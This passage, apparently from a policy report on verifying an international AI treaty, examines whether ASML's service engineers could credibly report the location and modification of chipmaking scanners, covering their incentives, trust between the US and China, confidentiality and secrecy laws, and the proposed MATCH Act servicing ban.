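A fine on ASML does not protect its engineers. Even if the company weighed its legal risks and wanted every violation reported, the only engineer who saw one might not report it. Or an engineer might want to report a violation when a manager with a sales target does not. An inspectorate would need to deal with these two problems separately.

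ASML's monopoly on EUV machines makes the company less afraid of its customers, but it probably also makes its engineers more afraid of losing their jobs. An EUV engineer who was let go could use that experience only on a project like the one in Shenzhen or at one of the few chipmakers that own EUV machines, and those chipmakers might not welcome someone known for reporting a customer. An engineer who repairs old DUV machines has more choice, since Nikon, Canon, independent repair firms and hundreds of ordinary chipmakers might all be hiring.

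Engineers have professional reputations to protect, which should make most of them careful. A false entry about an EUV machine, or an immersion machine with a resident team, could embarrass its author within days, but nobody might ever notice one about an old DUV machine that only one engineer visits each year. Reputation protects less well against deliberate silence, because the managers at ASML and its customers, whose opinions matter most to an engineer's career, value discretion. Gujarat's auditors presumably had reputations to protect too, but under the old system the plants that hired them had little use for auditors known for honesty.

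An engineer could face prison as well as dismissal if the government itself is cheating, because a report might break the country's secrecy laws. The risk is greatest for engineers who live there with their families. Someone who flies in for a week can file the report after leaving, though a government that suspected this might not let them leave. ASML could move a threatened engineer to a fab in another country, but it could not do the same for a whole local team. No bonus would make up for a serious risk of arrest, and the inspectorate's promise of lawyers and several years' pay would not get an engineer out of prison.

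An engineer may also be easier to bribe than the company. To buy ASML's silence, a state would have to offer something that mattered to a company with €9.6 billion in annual profit, while an engineer might accept a few years' salary. But the state would have to bribe everyone likely to notice a violation, which would be expensive and risky at a fab with dozens of resident engineers but easy at one with two.

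The inspectorate could lower the personal risk to engineers by asking them only to record facts. An engineer would photograph each serial plate and upload the machine's identity data without seeing the chipmaker's declaration, and inspectorate staff would compare the report with the declaration. If a machine was in the wrong building, the engineer might not know that the report had revealed a violation, and would not have accused anyone. Every engineer would send the same kind of report every week, so sending one would not single anyone out. The reports should go to the inspectorate and the vendor at the same time, so that no manager could hold one back.

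This would help with a machine's identity and location but not much with modifications, because an engineer who photographs an unfamiliar module has usually already realized that it should not be there. It also would not stop a government from arresting the whole team after the inspectorate acted on a report. The inspectorate could wait and present the discovery as the result of a routine visit, but it would lose some of the time that the report had saved.

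## Would governments trust reports from a vendor based in another country?

The companies that make the most advanced lithography machines on the open market are Dutch and Japanese, and both countries are allies of the United States. An AI treaty would have to bind China too. A report from an engineer at ASML, the Dutch vendor, would therefore have to satisfy the American and Chinese governments, which distrust each other and both have reasons to distrust ASML.

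### Whose fabs, and whose doubts

China's government would be the most likely to doubt reports on ASML's EUV machines, because nearly all of them are in Taiwan, the United States or other places friendly to the United States. More than 100 are in Taiwan, according to *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), a Dutch book by two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg News (Baazil and Koc, 2025). China has none, as far as anyone has shown publicly. It does have several hundred immersion machines, and the US government would be more likely to doubt reports on those.

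China has good reason to think that ASML cannot defy the United States. In 2018, the Dutch government approved a license to export EUV machines to China. In 2019, under US pressure, it decided not to renew the license before ASML had exported any of the machines, as Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* recounts. Baazil and Koc describe a White House meeting that July at which American officials warned the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, that if he let the machines go to China, ASML would lose its American parts, including a laser that only the San Diego company Cymer makes, and EUV production would stop. The United States could make the same threat over an inspection report it disliked.

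Baazil and Koc also found that ASML employees had told Dutch officials that the company could shut down EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. It is unclear whether ASML could do the same to immersion machines in China. But a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that any connection ASML can use to read a scanner's telemetry might also let it switch the scanner off.

Nikon and Canon would face similar suspicions. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands tightened its controls on ASML's DUV machines in September 2023 after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo.

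Washington's complaint is nearly the opposite. China was ASML's second-largest market in 2023, and Peter Wennink, its chief executive until 2024, openly criticized the US-led export controls. TechSpot's *US-China chip wars fueled by ideology, not facts* quotes him as saying ASML had "obligations" to its long-standing Chinese staff and customers. He suggested that some people in Washington might have seen him as a friend of China, an idea he dismissed.

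### Engineers under Chinese law

It is hard to find figures for how many of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese citizens. If China's share of ASML's roughly 10,000 support staff matched its 29.1 percent share of 2025 sales, about 2,900 of them would work there. The true number is probably lower, because EUV machines need the most engineers and China has no EUV machines. Most of the engineers in China are probably Chinese citizens, since ASML relies on local teams for nearly all repairs and foreigners would need visas.

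A 2017 Chinese law requires organizations and individuals to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. The US government could therefore suspect that a Chinese engineer's report contained only what Beijing allowed. China would have the same concern about reports from Arizona, where ASML's engineers are presumably mostly Americans living under American law.

A person's nationality is a poor guide to their honesty. ASML blamed one well-documented theft on a handful of its employees in Silicon Valley, who had various nationalities. They stole software to build a competing product and sell it to one of ASML's South Korean customers, and a California court awarded ASML $223 million. Other cases do involve China. Baazil and Koc mention a Chinese employee who was caught stealing confidential data at ASML's headquarters and then went to work for Huawei. Bloomberg's *How ASML’s big bet on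 China turned into headaches over data thefts* describes how thefts in China made it harder for the company to justify selling there. For a treaty, though, an engineer's nationality matters mainly because it affects which government can threaten the engineer and their family.

The IAEA lets states object to individual inspectors. Under its model safeguards agreement, the agency tells a state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse, though it can also withdraw its acceptance later. The IAEA must then propose somebody else, but if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, its director general can refer the matter to the agency's board. Iran used this right in September 2023 to remove about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to it. The IAEA protested but could not reinstate them.

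A treaty could apply the IAEA's rule on refusing inspectors to service engineers who file reports. The host government can already keep a foreign engineer out by denying a visa without giving a reason. Under the IAEA's rule, each refusal would be on record, and the inspectorate could respond by visiting that fab more often. Refusing an engineer would also harm the state more than refusing an inspector, because a broken scanner might stand idle until the vendor found another engineer. The rule's weakness is that a state could refuse all foreign engineers and accept only those who live under its own laws. Production would not suffer, because the vendor would still have a full service team.

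### The offer that ASML denies making

Baazil and Koc's book alleges that ASML offered to spy on China for the US. The alleged offer looks uncomfortably like using service engineers for a treaty. 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* summarizes the allegation from an account in the NL Times, an English-language Dutch news site.

In January 2023 the Dutch and American governments agreed to restrict exports of ASML's advanced DUV machines to China. The restrictions would begin that September and take full effect in January 2024. Until then, under an informal understanding, ASML would deliver only a limited number of machines it was already contracted to supply. According to the book, Wennink sold more than that. The Dutch government felt misled and humiliated, and Rutte told Wennink that Washington wanted ASML to win back its trust.

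Washington also wanted ASML to stop servicing the machines it had already sold to China. The book says Wennink proposed that ASML keep servicing them and have its engineers report on developments inside its Chinese customers' fabs. It quotes a senior US official as saying that ASML could be "Washington's eyes and ears in China."

ASML denies this. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), the company called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading." It also denied knowingly breaking any agreement with the Dutch, US or any other government. Before publication, it had told the writers in writing that statements in the book were highly inaccurate.

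Public evidence does not settle who is right. Baazil and Koc spoke to more than 100 people, mostly on condition of anonymity, and say that their important revelations always come from several sources and never from only one side. ASML did not cooperate with the book. *ASML deserved better* (van der Lugt, 2025), a column by a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, questions how independent some of the reporting on ASML has been. Van der Lugt writes that Koc admitted in a private conversation that the US government had deliberately leaked him the information behind certain ASML stories. That does not show that this story came from a leak, but an American official who wanted ASML out of China might have been happy to embarrass the company.

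Both accounts could be partly true. Someone at ASML might have argued that the West would lose its best view of Chinese fabs if it banned service, and an American official might have taken this as an offer to spy. If there was an offer, it did not end the dispute. In April 2024 the US government was still pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands* (2024).

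Under the alleged deal, a single rival government would have received information without China's knowledge, and the published account mentions no limit on what engineers could pass on. A treaty could require China's consent, send the reports to an international body and restrict them to a short list of facts. However, a Chinese security official could not confirm that an engineer who sends serial numbers to the inspectorate sends nothing to Washington. Even if the story of the deal were false, officials who found it plausible could distrust the engineers. China could also cite it as a reason to reject the whole arrangement, or to expel an engineer who had reported something inconvenient.

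Suspicion of spying helped discredit the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. Iraq had long called them spies, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspectors had found and destroyed many weapons, but that year the UN replaced their organization with one that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Service engineers would be harder to defend against such suspicion than the Iraq inspectors were, because they would still work for a company subject to one country's laws.

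The allegation has probably also made ASML less willing to take part. It complained that the book had damaged its reputation, so it is unlikely to volunteer its engineers for anything that resembles the story. It might accept a legal duty more easily, particularly if it could tell Chinese customers that their own government had signed the treaty.

### The EUV machine that Washington suspected

In June 2026, the US government challenged ASML's claim to know where its machines were. Bloomberg reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

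ASML had also prepared an internal presentation, described by Bloomberg, titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China." It listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. (The scanner model also has 314 machines.) ASML cited its online monitoring and its control over transport. The company thought it close to impossible for a machine to move unnoticed, because each one travels on several aircraft and needs constant servicing.

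American officials were not satisfied. Some told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications ASML was not acting in good faith. They mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment, which ASML denies. They would not show their evidence because it was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether it had any proof. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had raised similar suspicions before without producing evidence, and that it was unclear why the issue had come back or what the administration wanted.

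Outside Washington, many people did not believe the claim. By June 24, the South China Morning Post was calling it a ridiculed rumor in the headline of *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforced its export rules very strictly. At the end of July, Gilli and colleagues noted that the US government had still published no evidence. Since then, the US government does not appear to have proved the accusation or publicly withdrawn it.

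The episode is an imperfect test of whether governments would trust a vendor. The administration may have had motives besides finding a machine, since Washington had proposed a law that April to make allies match its export controls. ASML had an obvious interest in denying the accusation, and no inspectorate existed that could visit the machines and report to both sides. Still, ASML's records did not end the argument, even though it was dealing with an ally of its own country about the type of machine it tracks most closely. China would have less reason to accept the same records as proof that nobody had moved a machine to a secret American site.

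### What a vendor's records can prove

ASML's public statement covered what it had shipped, and its presentation reported "no indication" of a machine in China. Neither proves that no machine is there. A machine could reach China in several ways, and ASML's records would be more useful against some than others.

| How China could have an EUV machine | What ASML's records might reveal | What an inspectorate could check |
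|---|---|---|
| Someone removed a working machine from a fab | Telemetry stopped, or engineers found it missing | All 314 working machines |
| Someone removed a retired machine | Its last known location | All 26 retired machines, or their remains |
| ASML built a machine and kept it off the list | Little, because ASML would have falsified the records | Suppliers' deliveries of major parts |
| Someone assembled a machine from ASML parts | Orders that do not match known repairs | Parts records at ASML, its suppliers and its customers |
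| China built its own | Nothing | Suspect sites, with the help of intelligence |

The first two possibilities would be fairly cheap to rule out. In the scanner model, one inspection at each of the 60 sites would take 240 person-days and cost about €1.1 million. Inspecting the retired machines would add to this, and inspectors might have to identify some of them from parts. If inspectors found all 340 machines on ASML's list, Washington could rule out that any of them had gone missing, though it could still suspect that the list had left out a machine.

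The inspectorate could look for a 341st machine by checking how many mirrors Zeiss has delivered, since only Zeiss can make them. If Zeiss had delivered enough for 345 machines, ASML would have to account for the other five sets, which might be spares or awaiting assembly. ASML owns a minority stake in the Zeiss business that makes the mirrors, so the two companies' records are not completely independent, but the companies would still have to falsify both sets of records to hide a machine.

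Parts are harder to track than whole machines. In late 2025 the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied parts to Chinese customers, including a subsidiary of a state-owned defense group. In its correspondence with Nieuwsuur (2025), ASML deferred to the Dutch government's rules when asked whether it felt responsible for deliveries that might strengthen China's military. Van der Lugt criticized the program for not establishing which parts ASML had delivered or which systems they were for, and argued that the Dutch government lacks the staff and expertise to vet every component. According to Tom's Hardware, building an EUV machine from spare parts is impossible. But China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines, so parts records could matter even if no complete machine is missing.

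A little arithmetic shows why ASML's presentation might persuade one official and not another. Suppose both think there is a 10 percent chance that China has an ASML machine, which is odds of 1 to 9. Let *c* be the chance that ASML would deny it even if it were true, either because it did not know or because it was hiding the fact. Assume that ASML would certainly deny it if it were false. Then:

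odds after the denial = *c* × odds before the denial

An official who trusts ASML might put *c* at 0.1, in which case the denial reduces the probability from 10 percent to about 1 percent. An official who suspects bad faith might put *c* at 0.9, and the probability then falls only to about 9 percent. More records from ASML would hardly change that official's mind, because a company willing to lie once could presumably provide those records too. A visit by inspectors the official trusts would be more persuasive.

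An engineer's report that something is wrong would be much easier to use than a report that everything is in order. If an ASML engineer reported a missing machine, the inspectorate wouldn't have to rely on the engineer's word, because it could send two people to look for about €18,000 at the model's rates. The vendor's home government could arrange false alarms to get inspectors into a rival's fab, but repeated false alarms would soon discredit the vendor. Checking a report that everything is in order requires the visit that the report was supposed to replace. Most of the savings in the scanner model depend on governments accepting such reports without a visit.

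### How to make the reports more credible

Mixed-nationality teams would help most where a government can threaten local engineers. Suppose an engineer from another country worked in each fab one week in four and always reported a missing machine. If a machine disappeared at a random time, the inspectorate would learn of it after about eight days on average, compared with 15 days under monthly inspections. A state that waited for the engineer to leave before removing a machine would have at most three weeks before the inspectorate found out. Fifteen engineers could cover 60 fabs.

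Those 15 engineers would spend about 3,900 working days a year in the fabs, more than the 2,880 that monthly inspections would take. The arrangement therefore saves money only if the vendor has enough repair work to keep them busy. Governments would also care about the engineers' nationalities. A Dutch engineer in Arizona might not reassure China, and an American in Shanghai could alarm it. In October 2022 the US government restricted Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, so American engineers might not be allowed to do the work there. Engineers from countries that both sides consider neutral would be more acceptable, but ASML may not have enough of them with the right skills.

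Sending the reports only to the inspectorate would partly address China's fear of espionage. The vendor would not need a copy, since no manager could hold back a report that an engineer sent directly. The inspectorate could then keep from the vendor anything extra that an engineer notices, such as an unfamiliar scanner in the next bay. But ASML already knows the serial number and location of any machine it services, and the Dutch government could demand that information with or without a treaty.

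A short, fixed form would probably reassure China more. If every report contained only a serial number, a location, a date and a photograph of the serial plate, China could see in advance exactly what information would leave the country. But this form would exclude reports on unfamiliar scanners, which are among the most useful things a resident engineer could provide. It also would not stop an engineer from talking to an intelligence officer at home, or address Washington's worry that the information on the form might be false.

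A treaty could also impose the same duties on Chinese vendors. China would find it easier to accept reports from ASML's engineers if its own companies' engineers had to file them too. These duties would cover few machines at first, because China's planned output of immersion machines is far below ASML's, according to Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (2026). They would matter more if Chinese machines replaced ASML's.

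However, equal duties would not give each side equal information. American fabs do not use Chinese scanners, so China would depend on a Dutch company's engineers for reports from Arizona, while the United States would depend on a Chinese state-owned company for reports on Chinese-made machines. Argentina and Brazil avoided this problem in their nuclear agreement by having each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The closest equivalent would be to let China choose some of the engineers who report on American fabs and let the United States choose some of those who report on Chinese fabs. Each country would then be letting people chosen by its rival into the most secret parts of its chip industry, and both might prefer ordinary inspectors.

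## Would chipmakers object, and could the engineers lose access?

Even if governments trusted the engineers' reports, chipmakers would have to agree to let the engineers write them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete with one another, and all three use ASML's EUV machines. They let ASML's engineers into their fabs on the understanding that the engineers will keep what they learn confidential.

### What a rival could learn

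To repair a scanner, an engineer often needs to see the chipmaker's settings. These include the dose (how much light each exposure uses), the focus, and the corrections that keep each layer aligned with the one below. Chipmakers can spend years finding settings that work, and a rival could save time by copying them. An engineer also knows which machines keep breaking down and may know that a new process is in trouble, which a competitor bidding for the same orders would want to know.

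A report that gave only a serial number and a location would contain none of this, but even a list of machines has commercial value. ASML's latest standard EUV model could make about 1.9 million exposures a year if it never stopped. Assuming a process uses 20 EUV layers, that is enough for about 96,000 wafers. A rival that saw five new serial numbers at a TSMC fab would learn that TSMC could soon print up to 480,000 more wafers a year.

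Chipmakers have some reason to worry about vendors. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking tools. The prosecutors alleged he had persuaded TSMC staff to pass him secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometer process so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win orders. Tokyo Electron is the kind of company whose engineers work in TSMC's fabs, though the alleged leak did not come through service work.

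ASML already knows where its customers' machines are, and they accept this because ASML would lose a great deal by leaking the locations. An inspectorate would answer to many governments, some of which own or subsidize chipmakers. TSMC would probably worry more about officials from China, SMIC's home country, reading the inspectorate's files than about what ASML knows. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by telling member governments only whether the engineers' reports match the declarations.

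### Would a treaty override a confidentiality agreement?

Chipmakers and lithography vendors seldom publish their service contracts, but confidentiality agreements between large companies are fairly standard. The vendor may use the customer's information only to do the job, may share it only with staff who need it, and must protect it for years after the contract ends. Site rules also restrict engineers. TSMC has long banned camera phones from its fabs, so an engineer would need an approved camera to photograph a serial plate.

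Non-disclosure agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so they would probably allow the weekly report if the country where the fab stands made it a legal duty. The vendor often has to warn the chipmaker first, so that the chipmaker can object. That would be harmless for a routine report whose contents everyone knows in advance, but a warning about a hidden module would give the chipmaker time to remove it. The law would have to cancel the duty to warn in such cases. The 2025 draft treaty would void non-disclosure agreements that stop suppliers from reporting violations, but this may not cover routine reports that everything is in order.

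How the duty became law would vary by country. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, even when a statute conflicts with them, whereas the US Congress would probably have to pass a law. Taiwan, where many of the EUV machines are, cannot join most treaties because most governments do not recognize it as a state. However, the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that also involves the United States, which is a precedent for inspecting sites there without Taiwan joining a treaty.

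Taiwan might also have to change its secrecy law. Under its National Security Act, passing trade secrets in core technologies to China or other foreign powers is punishable by 5 to 12 years in prison, and prosecutors used the act in the Tokyo Electron case. If China helped to govern the inspectorate, an engineer in Taiwan might reasonably fear that sending it reports would break this law.

Chemical companies had similar fears about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention binds its inspectors to secrecy, and in the most intrusive inspections it lets a plant cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. A scanner treaty could copy both rules. But the second would be hard to apply to service engineers, because they cannot repair a machine while it is covered.

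### Engineers and Chinese secrecy law

Several Chinese laws might forbid an engineer to report on a fab.

In 2023, China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law to cover not only state secrets but also illegally giving foreign organizations other documents or data that bear on national security or interests. The law does not define this material exactly, and a count of the immersion machines in a SMIC fab could easily qualify. State security officials can stop a suspect from leaving the country.

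China's State Secrets Law lets the authorities classify information about the economy, science and technology as well as defense. Under the Criminal Law, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years in prison, and especially serious cases can bring a life sentence. Illegally giving trade secrets to a foreign organization has also been a crime since 2021.

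Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies and individuals from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. An international inspectorate may be neither, but ASML's lawyers would not want to risk a violation. For serious breaches, the authorities could fine ASML up to 5 million yuan (about €600,000), which it could easily afford, but they could also suspend its business.

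China has detained people in ordinary commercial jobs under its rules on collecting information. In March 2023, the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees for about two years. That month they also detained an executive of the Japanese drugmaker Astellas, and in 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. Neither case involved lithography. The authorities published few details of what the executive had done, so it is hard for others to know what to avoid.

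A treaty could remove much of this risk if China wrote it into domestic law. Most of the criminal provisions punish giving information *illegally*, so at least formally, they would not apply to an engineer who sent a report that Chinese law required. Article 36 requires officials to handle foreign requests for data in line with the treaties China has joined. China also has experience with this kind of legislation, since it has regulations on the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls, and international inspectors visit its chemical plants.

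The protection would cover only what the law listed, so an engineer who added a note about an unfamiliar scanner in the next bay would be subject to the ordinary secrecy laws for that note. The form should therefore include a direct question about whether anyone has modified the machine since its last service, so that the engineer can legally answer it truthfully. Under China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023, carrying out treaties must not harm the country's sovereignty or security, which would give an official who wanted to stop a report a legal reason to do so. A treaty could make blocking reports harder by listing facts that no member may classify, such as a scanner's serial number, location and configuration.

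### How a chipmaker could respond

A chipmaker's easiest response would be to control where engineers go. It could escort them to the broken machine, screen off the others, and keep the forbidden work in another building. Chipmakers have good commercial reasons to restrict visitors, so an inspectorate would find it hard to object. The engineers could still confirm the identity of the machines they serviced, but they would be much less likely to notice an undeclared one.

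Cutting the connection between a machine and ASML would cost more, because second-line engineers often work remotely. Suppose losing their remote help made one repair a month take four hours longer. At €1,000 a minute, the delays would cost about €2.9 million a year per machine, or €58 million for a fab with 20 machines. Few chipmakers would pay that much to hide a serial number, but a government might pay it to hide a violation.

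Chipmakers could also use other engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis based partly on conversations with people in the industry, finds that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers for China locally and bring in only some specialists from abroad. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ChinaTalk expects that if the toolmakers left, the same engineers would keep fixing the same machines for higher pay.

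A chipmaker that wanted to avoid the reports could hire those engineers without waiting for the vendor to leave. A treaty could counter this by requiring reports from whoever services a scanner, including subcontractors and the chipmaker's own technicians. But a report from the chipmaker's own technician would be little better evidence than the chipmaker's declaration.

Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. The laser in an immersion machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorized copies of many chipmaking parts are already on sale. An owner who relied on such parts would gradually end up with a machine that ASML's engineers no longer recognized.

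Chinese chipmakers could avoid foreign engineers altogether by buying domestic scanners, but Chinese companies will not make enough immersion machines to replace ASML's for years. Owners of EUV machines do not have that option and cannot easily service the machines themselves, so their best response would probably be to lobby against the reports before any government signed the treaty. Their governments would listen, because TSMC and Samsung are very important to their home economies and the US government bought about a tenth of Intel in 2025.

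### Would repairs suffer?

If chipmakers thought inspectors would read the engineers' pass-down reports, their lawyers would want a say in the wording. That could make the reports vaguer, and a vague note could add hours to the next engineer's work.

A duty to report could also put people in some danger. The lasers in DUV machines use toxic fluorine gas, and EUV machines use hydrogen, which can explode, so engineers need customers to tell them what has been done to a machine. A customer that had fitted an unauthorized part might not mention it, and the engineer would find out only after taking the cover off. However, a customer that was breaking the treaty would probably hide the part from ASML even if engineers had no duty to report. The duty would do more harm if it also made honest customers cautious about what they told engineers.

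No published study seems to have tested this on service engineers. In 1975, the FAA asked pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Few did, because the FAA could also punish them. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, began collecting the reports and removing the names. Pilots and other aviation workers have since filed well over a million. The FAA promised not to use the reports against them, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

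An inspectorate could apply the same lesson by never asking for the repair notes. The engineer would send only the short, fixed form, and details of the fault would stay between the vendor and the customer. However, the inspectorate would then miss some of the best evidence of unusual use or unexplained parts, which is in the notes. It could reserve a right to see them once it had found a discrepancy, although chipmakers' lawyers would certainly scrutinize that clause.

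### When American engineers left Chinese fabs

Export controls can also lead vendors to withdraw their engineers. On October 7, 2022, the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a license and restricted supplies of American equipment. Within a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting machines already installed at YMTC, a large Chinese memory chipmaker, and were withdrawing staff stationed there. ASML, although Dutch, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC soon obtained one-year permissions to keep supplying their own fabs in China.

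YMTC's fabs kept running. By 2025 TechInsights, a firm that buys chips and takes them apart, had found YMTC selling a newer generation of memory. This is only weak evidence that a Chinese fab could manage without ASML, because YMTC could still get Dutch and Japanese service, and Chinese companies make good substitutes for some American tools, particularly for etching. ChinaTalk reports that KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials still cannot service advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can.

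The withdrawal also reduced what outsiders could learn about YMTC. Taking apart a memory chip shows what the company can make, but not how many machines it has or what it has done to them. A Lam Research engineer who had stayed in the fab could have answered both questions, at least for Lam's machines.

Washington then pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML's service as well. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licenses to service machines and supply spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. Whether or not those licenses were renewed, ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2026, and the US Congress was trying to pass a law to stop it.

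### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in both houses of Congress in April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking equipment a deadline to match American restrictions on China. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines, which it could do because the machines contain American technology. The deadline is 150 days according to most press reports, including *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

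The bill's treatment of servicing has changed. The House version, as introduced, sought to require licenses for all servicing at covered Chinese fabs, "with a licensing policy of denial." The Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the lead sponsor's summary, lists every fab of five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, as covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewritten text that Baumgartner offered later in April, allows 240 days instead of 150. It still presumes that the government will refuse licenses to export equipment. It also requires a license for servicing, but its main clauses do not repeat that presumption for servicing.

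The rewritten text defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and even passing on good maintenance practice. Receiving a machine's telemetry might not count as servicing, but a chipmaker would have little reason to send data to a vendor that could not use it to help. A ban would therefore probably deprive an inspectorate of the telemetry as well as the engineers. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt, so ASML's engineers could still visit Samsung's fab in Xi'an but might need a license to enter SMIC's.

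The bill was not law as of December 8, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, but neither house had held a floor vote by July 22, according to TrendForce (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 7, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reported that Congress was due to vote later that month. The next day, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and expected it might slip to the next year.

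ASML mainly argues that the act would defeat its own purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to a report in Chinese state media, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). This is plausible because a fab that cannot get its ASML machines repaired will have to buy worse Chinese ones. But China has been trying to replace foreign lithography machines for years, so the act may add little to that effort.

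The company also has a lot of money at stake. Dassen estimated that a full servicing ban could cut its revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, based on 2025 sales. The service revenue usually cited is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen's figure presumably also includes lost sales of new machines that customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them.

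China could also penalise ASML for obeying. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, IO+ reports. The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the act passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it, according to Stan.

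### The case for a servicing ban

Supporters of the ban have a serious argument, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on foreign immersion machines, and every repair by an ASML engineer helps it make more. A sales ban doesn't affect machines that China has already bought, and IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. It also reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. IO+ quotes FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, as calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain."

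Another argument is fairness to American companies, which lost their service business in advanced Chinese fabs in 2022 while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept theirs. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also argues that Beijing will eventually push ASML out of the Chinese market. If he is right, the engineers will lose access to Chinese fabs whatever Congress does.

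Above all, no AI treaty exists, so ASML's engineers have no inspectorate to report to. SMIC, meanwhile, already makes chips with ASML's help. An American official who wants to slow Chinese AI currently has little reason to give up a servicing ban for a scheme that nobody has proposed to Beijing.

How well the ban would work is uncertain. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would all stop within a year, but ChinaTalk itself expects Chinese fabs to keep running because local engineers could do much of the work. It is less confident about lithography than about other tools, and thinks advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years if ASML's machines failed.

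### A ban would also remove the observers

A treaty would have less need for observers in China if every immersion machine there stopped. But if only half stopped, local engineers would keep the rest running, perhaps with copied parts. An inspectorate would most want to know about those machines, and no foreign company would know what they were being used for.

The scanner model would barely change, because it covers only EUV machines and China has none. Inspectors could also replace some of the lost reports on immersion machines. Suppose China's roughly 300 immersion machines are at 30 sites, and inspectors had been visiting every three months because engineers were reporting every week. Going back to monthly visits would take 960 more person-days a year and cost about €4.4 million, far less than the billions that the ban would cost ASML. But the inspectorate would need about 19 more inspectors,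 and the engineers could leave within days, as the American engineers at YMTC did. It would have to keep some inspectors in reserve or accept several months of poor coverage.

The main reason to want the engineers at immersion machines is what they know about modifications, and extra visits by inspectors would not replace that knowledge. The inspectorate could hire former ASML engineers as inspectors, but they would see each machine for only an hour or two a month, with its covers on.

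A ban would also weaken the threat to withhold parts and service from Chinese fabs that refuse inspectors, because that threat works only while the fabs depend on ASML. After a few years without ASML, the surviving fabs would have their own engineers and suppliers and would care much less about access to ASML's.

Congress could keep both options open by writing an exception into the act. The rewritten text requires a license for servicing instead of forbidding it, so the Commerce Department could in principle license visits by engineers who also report to an inspectorate. It would probably have to let them do some repairs, because a fab would not stop a machine for an engineer who could only look at it. Supporters of the ban would then reasonably ask whether the reports justified the additional AI chips that China could make with the repaired machines.

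## Which parts of service work could an inspectorate check for itself?

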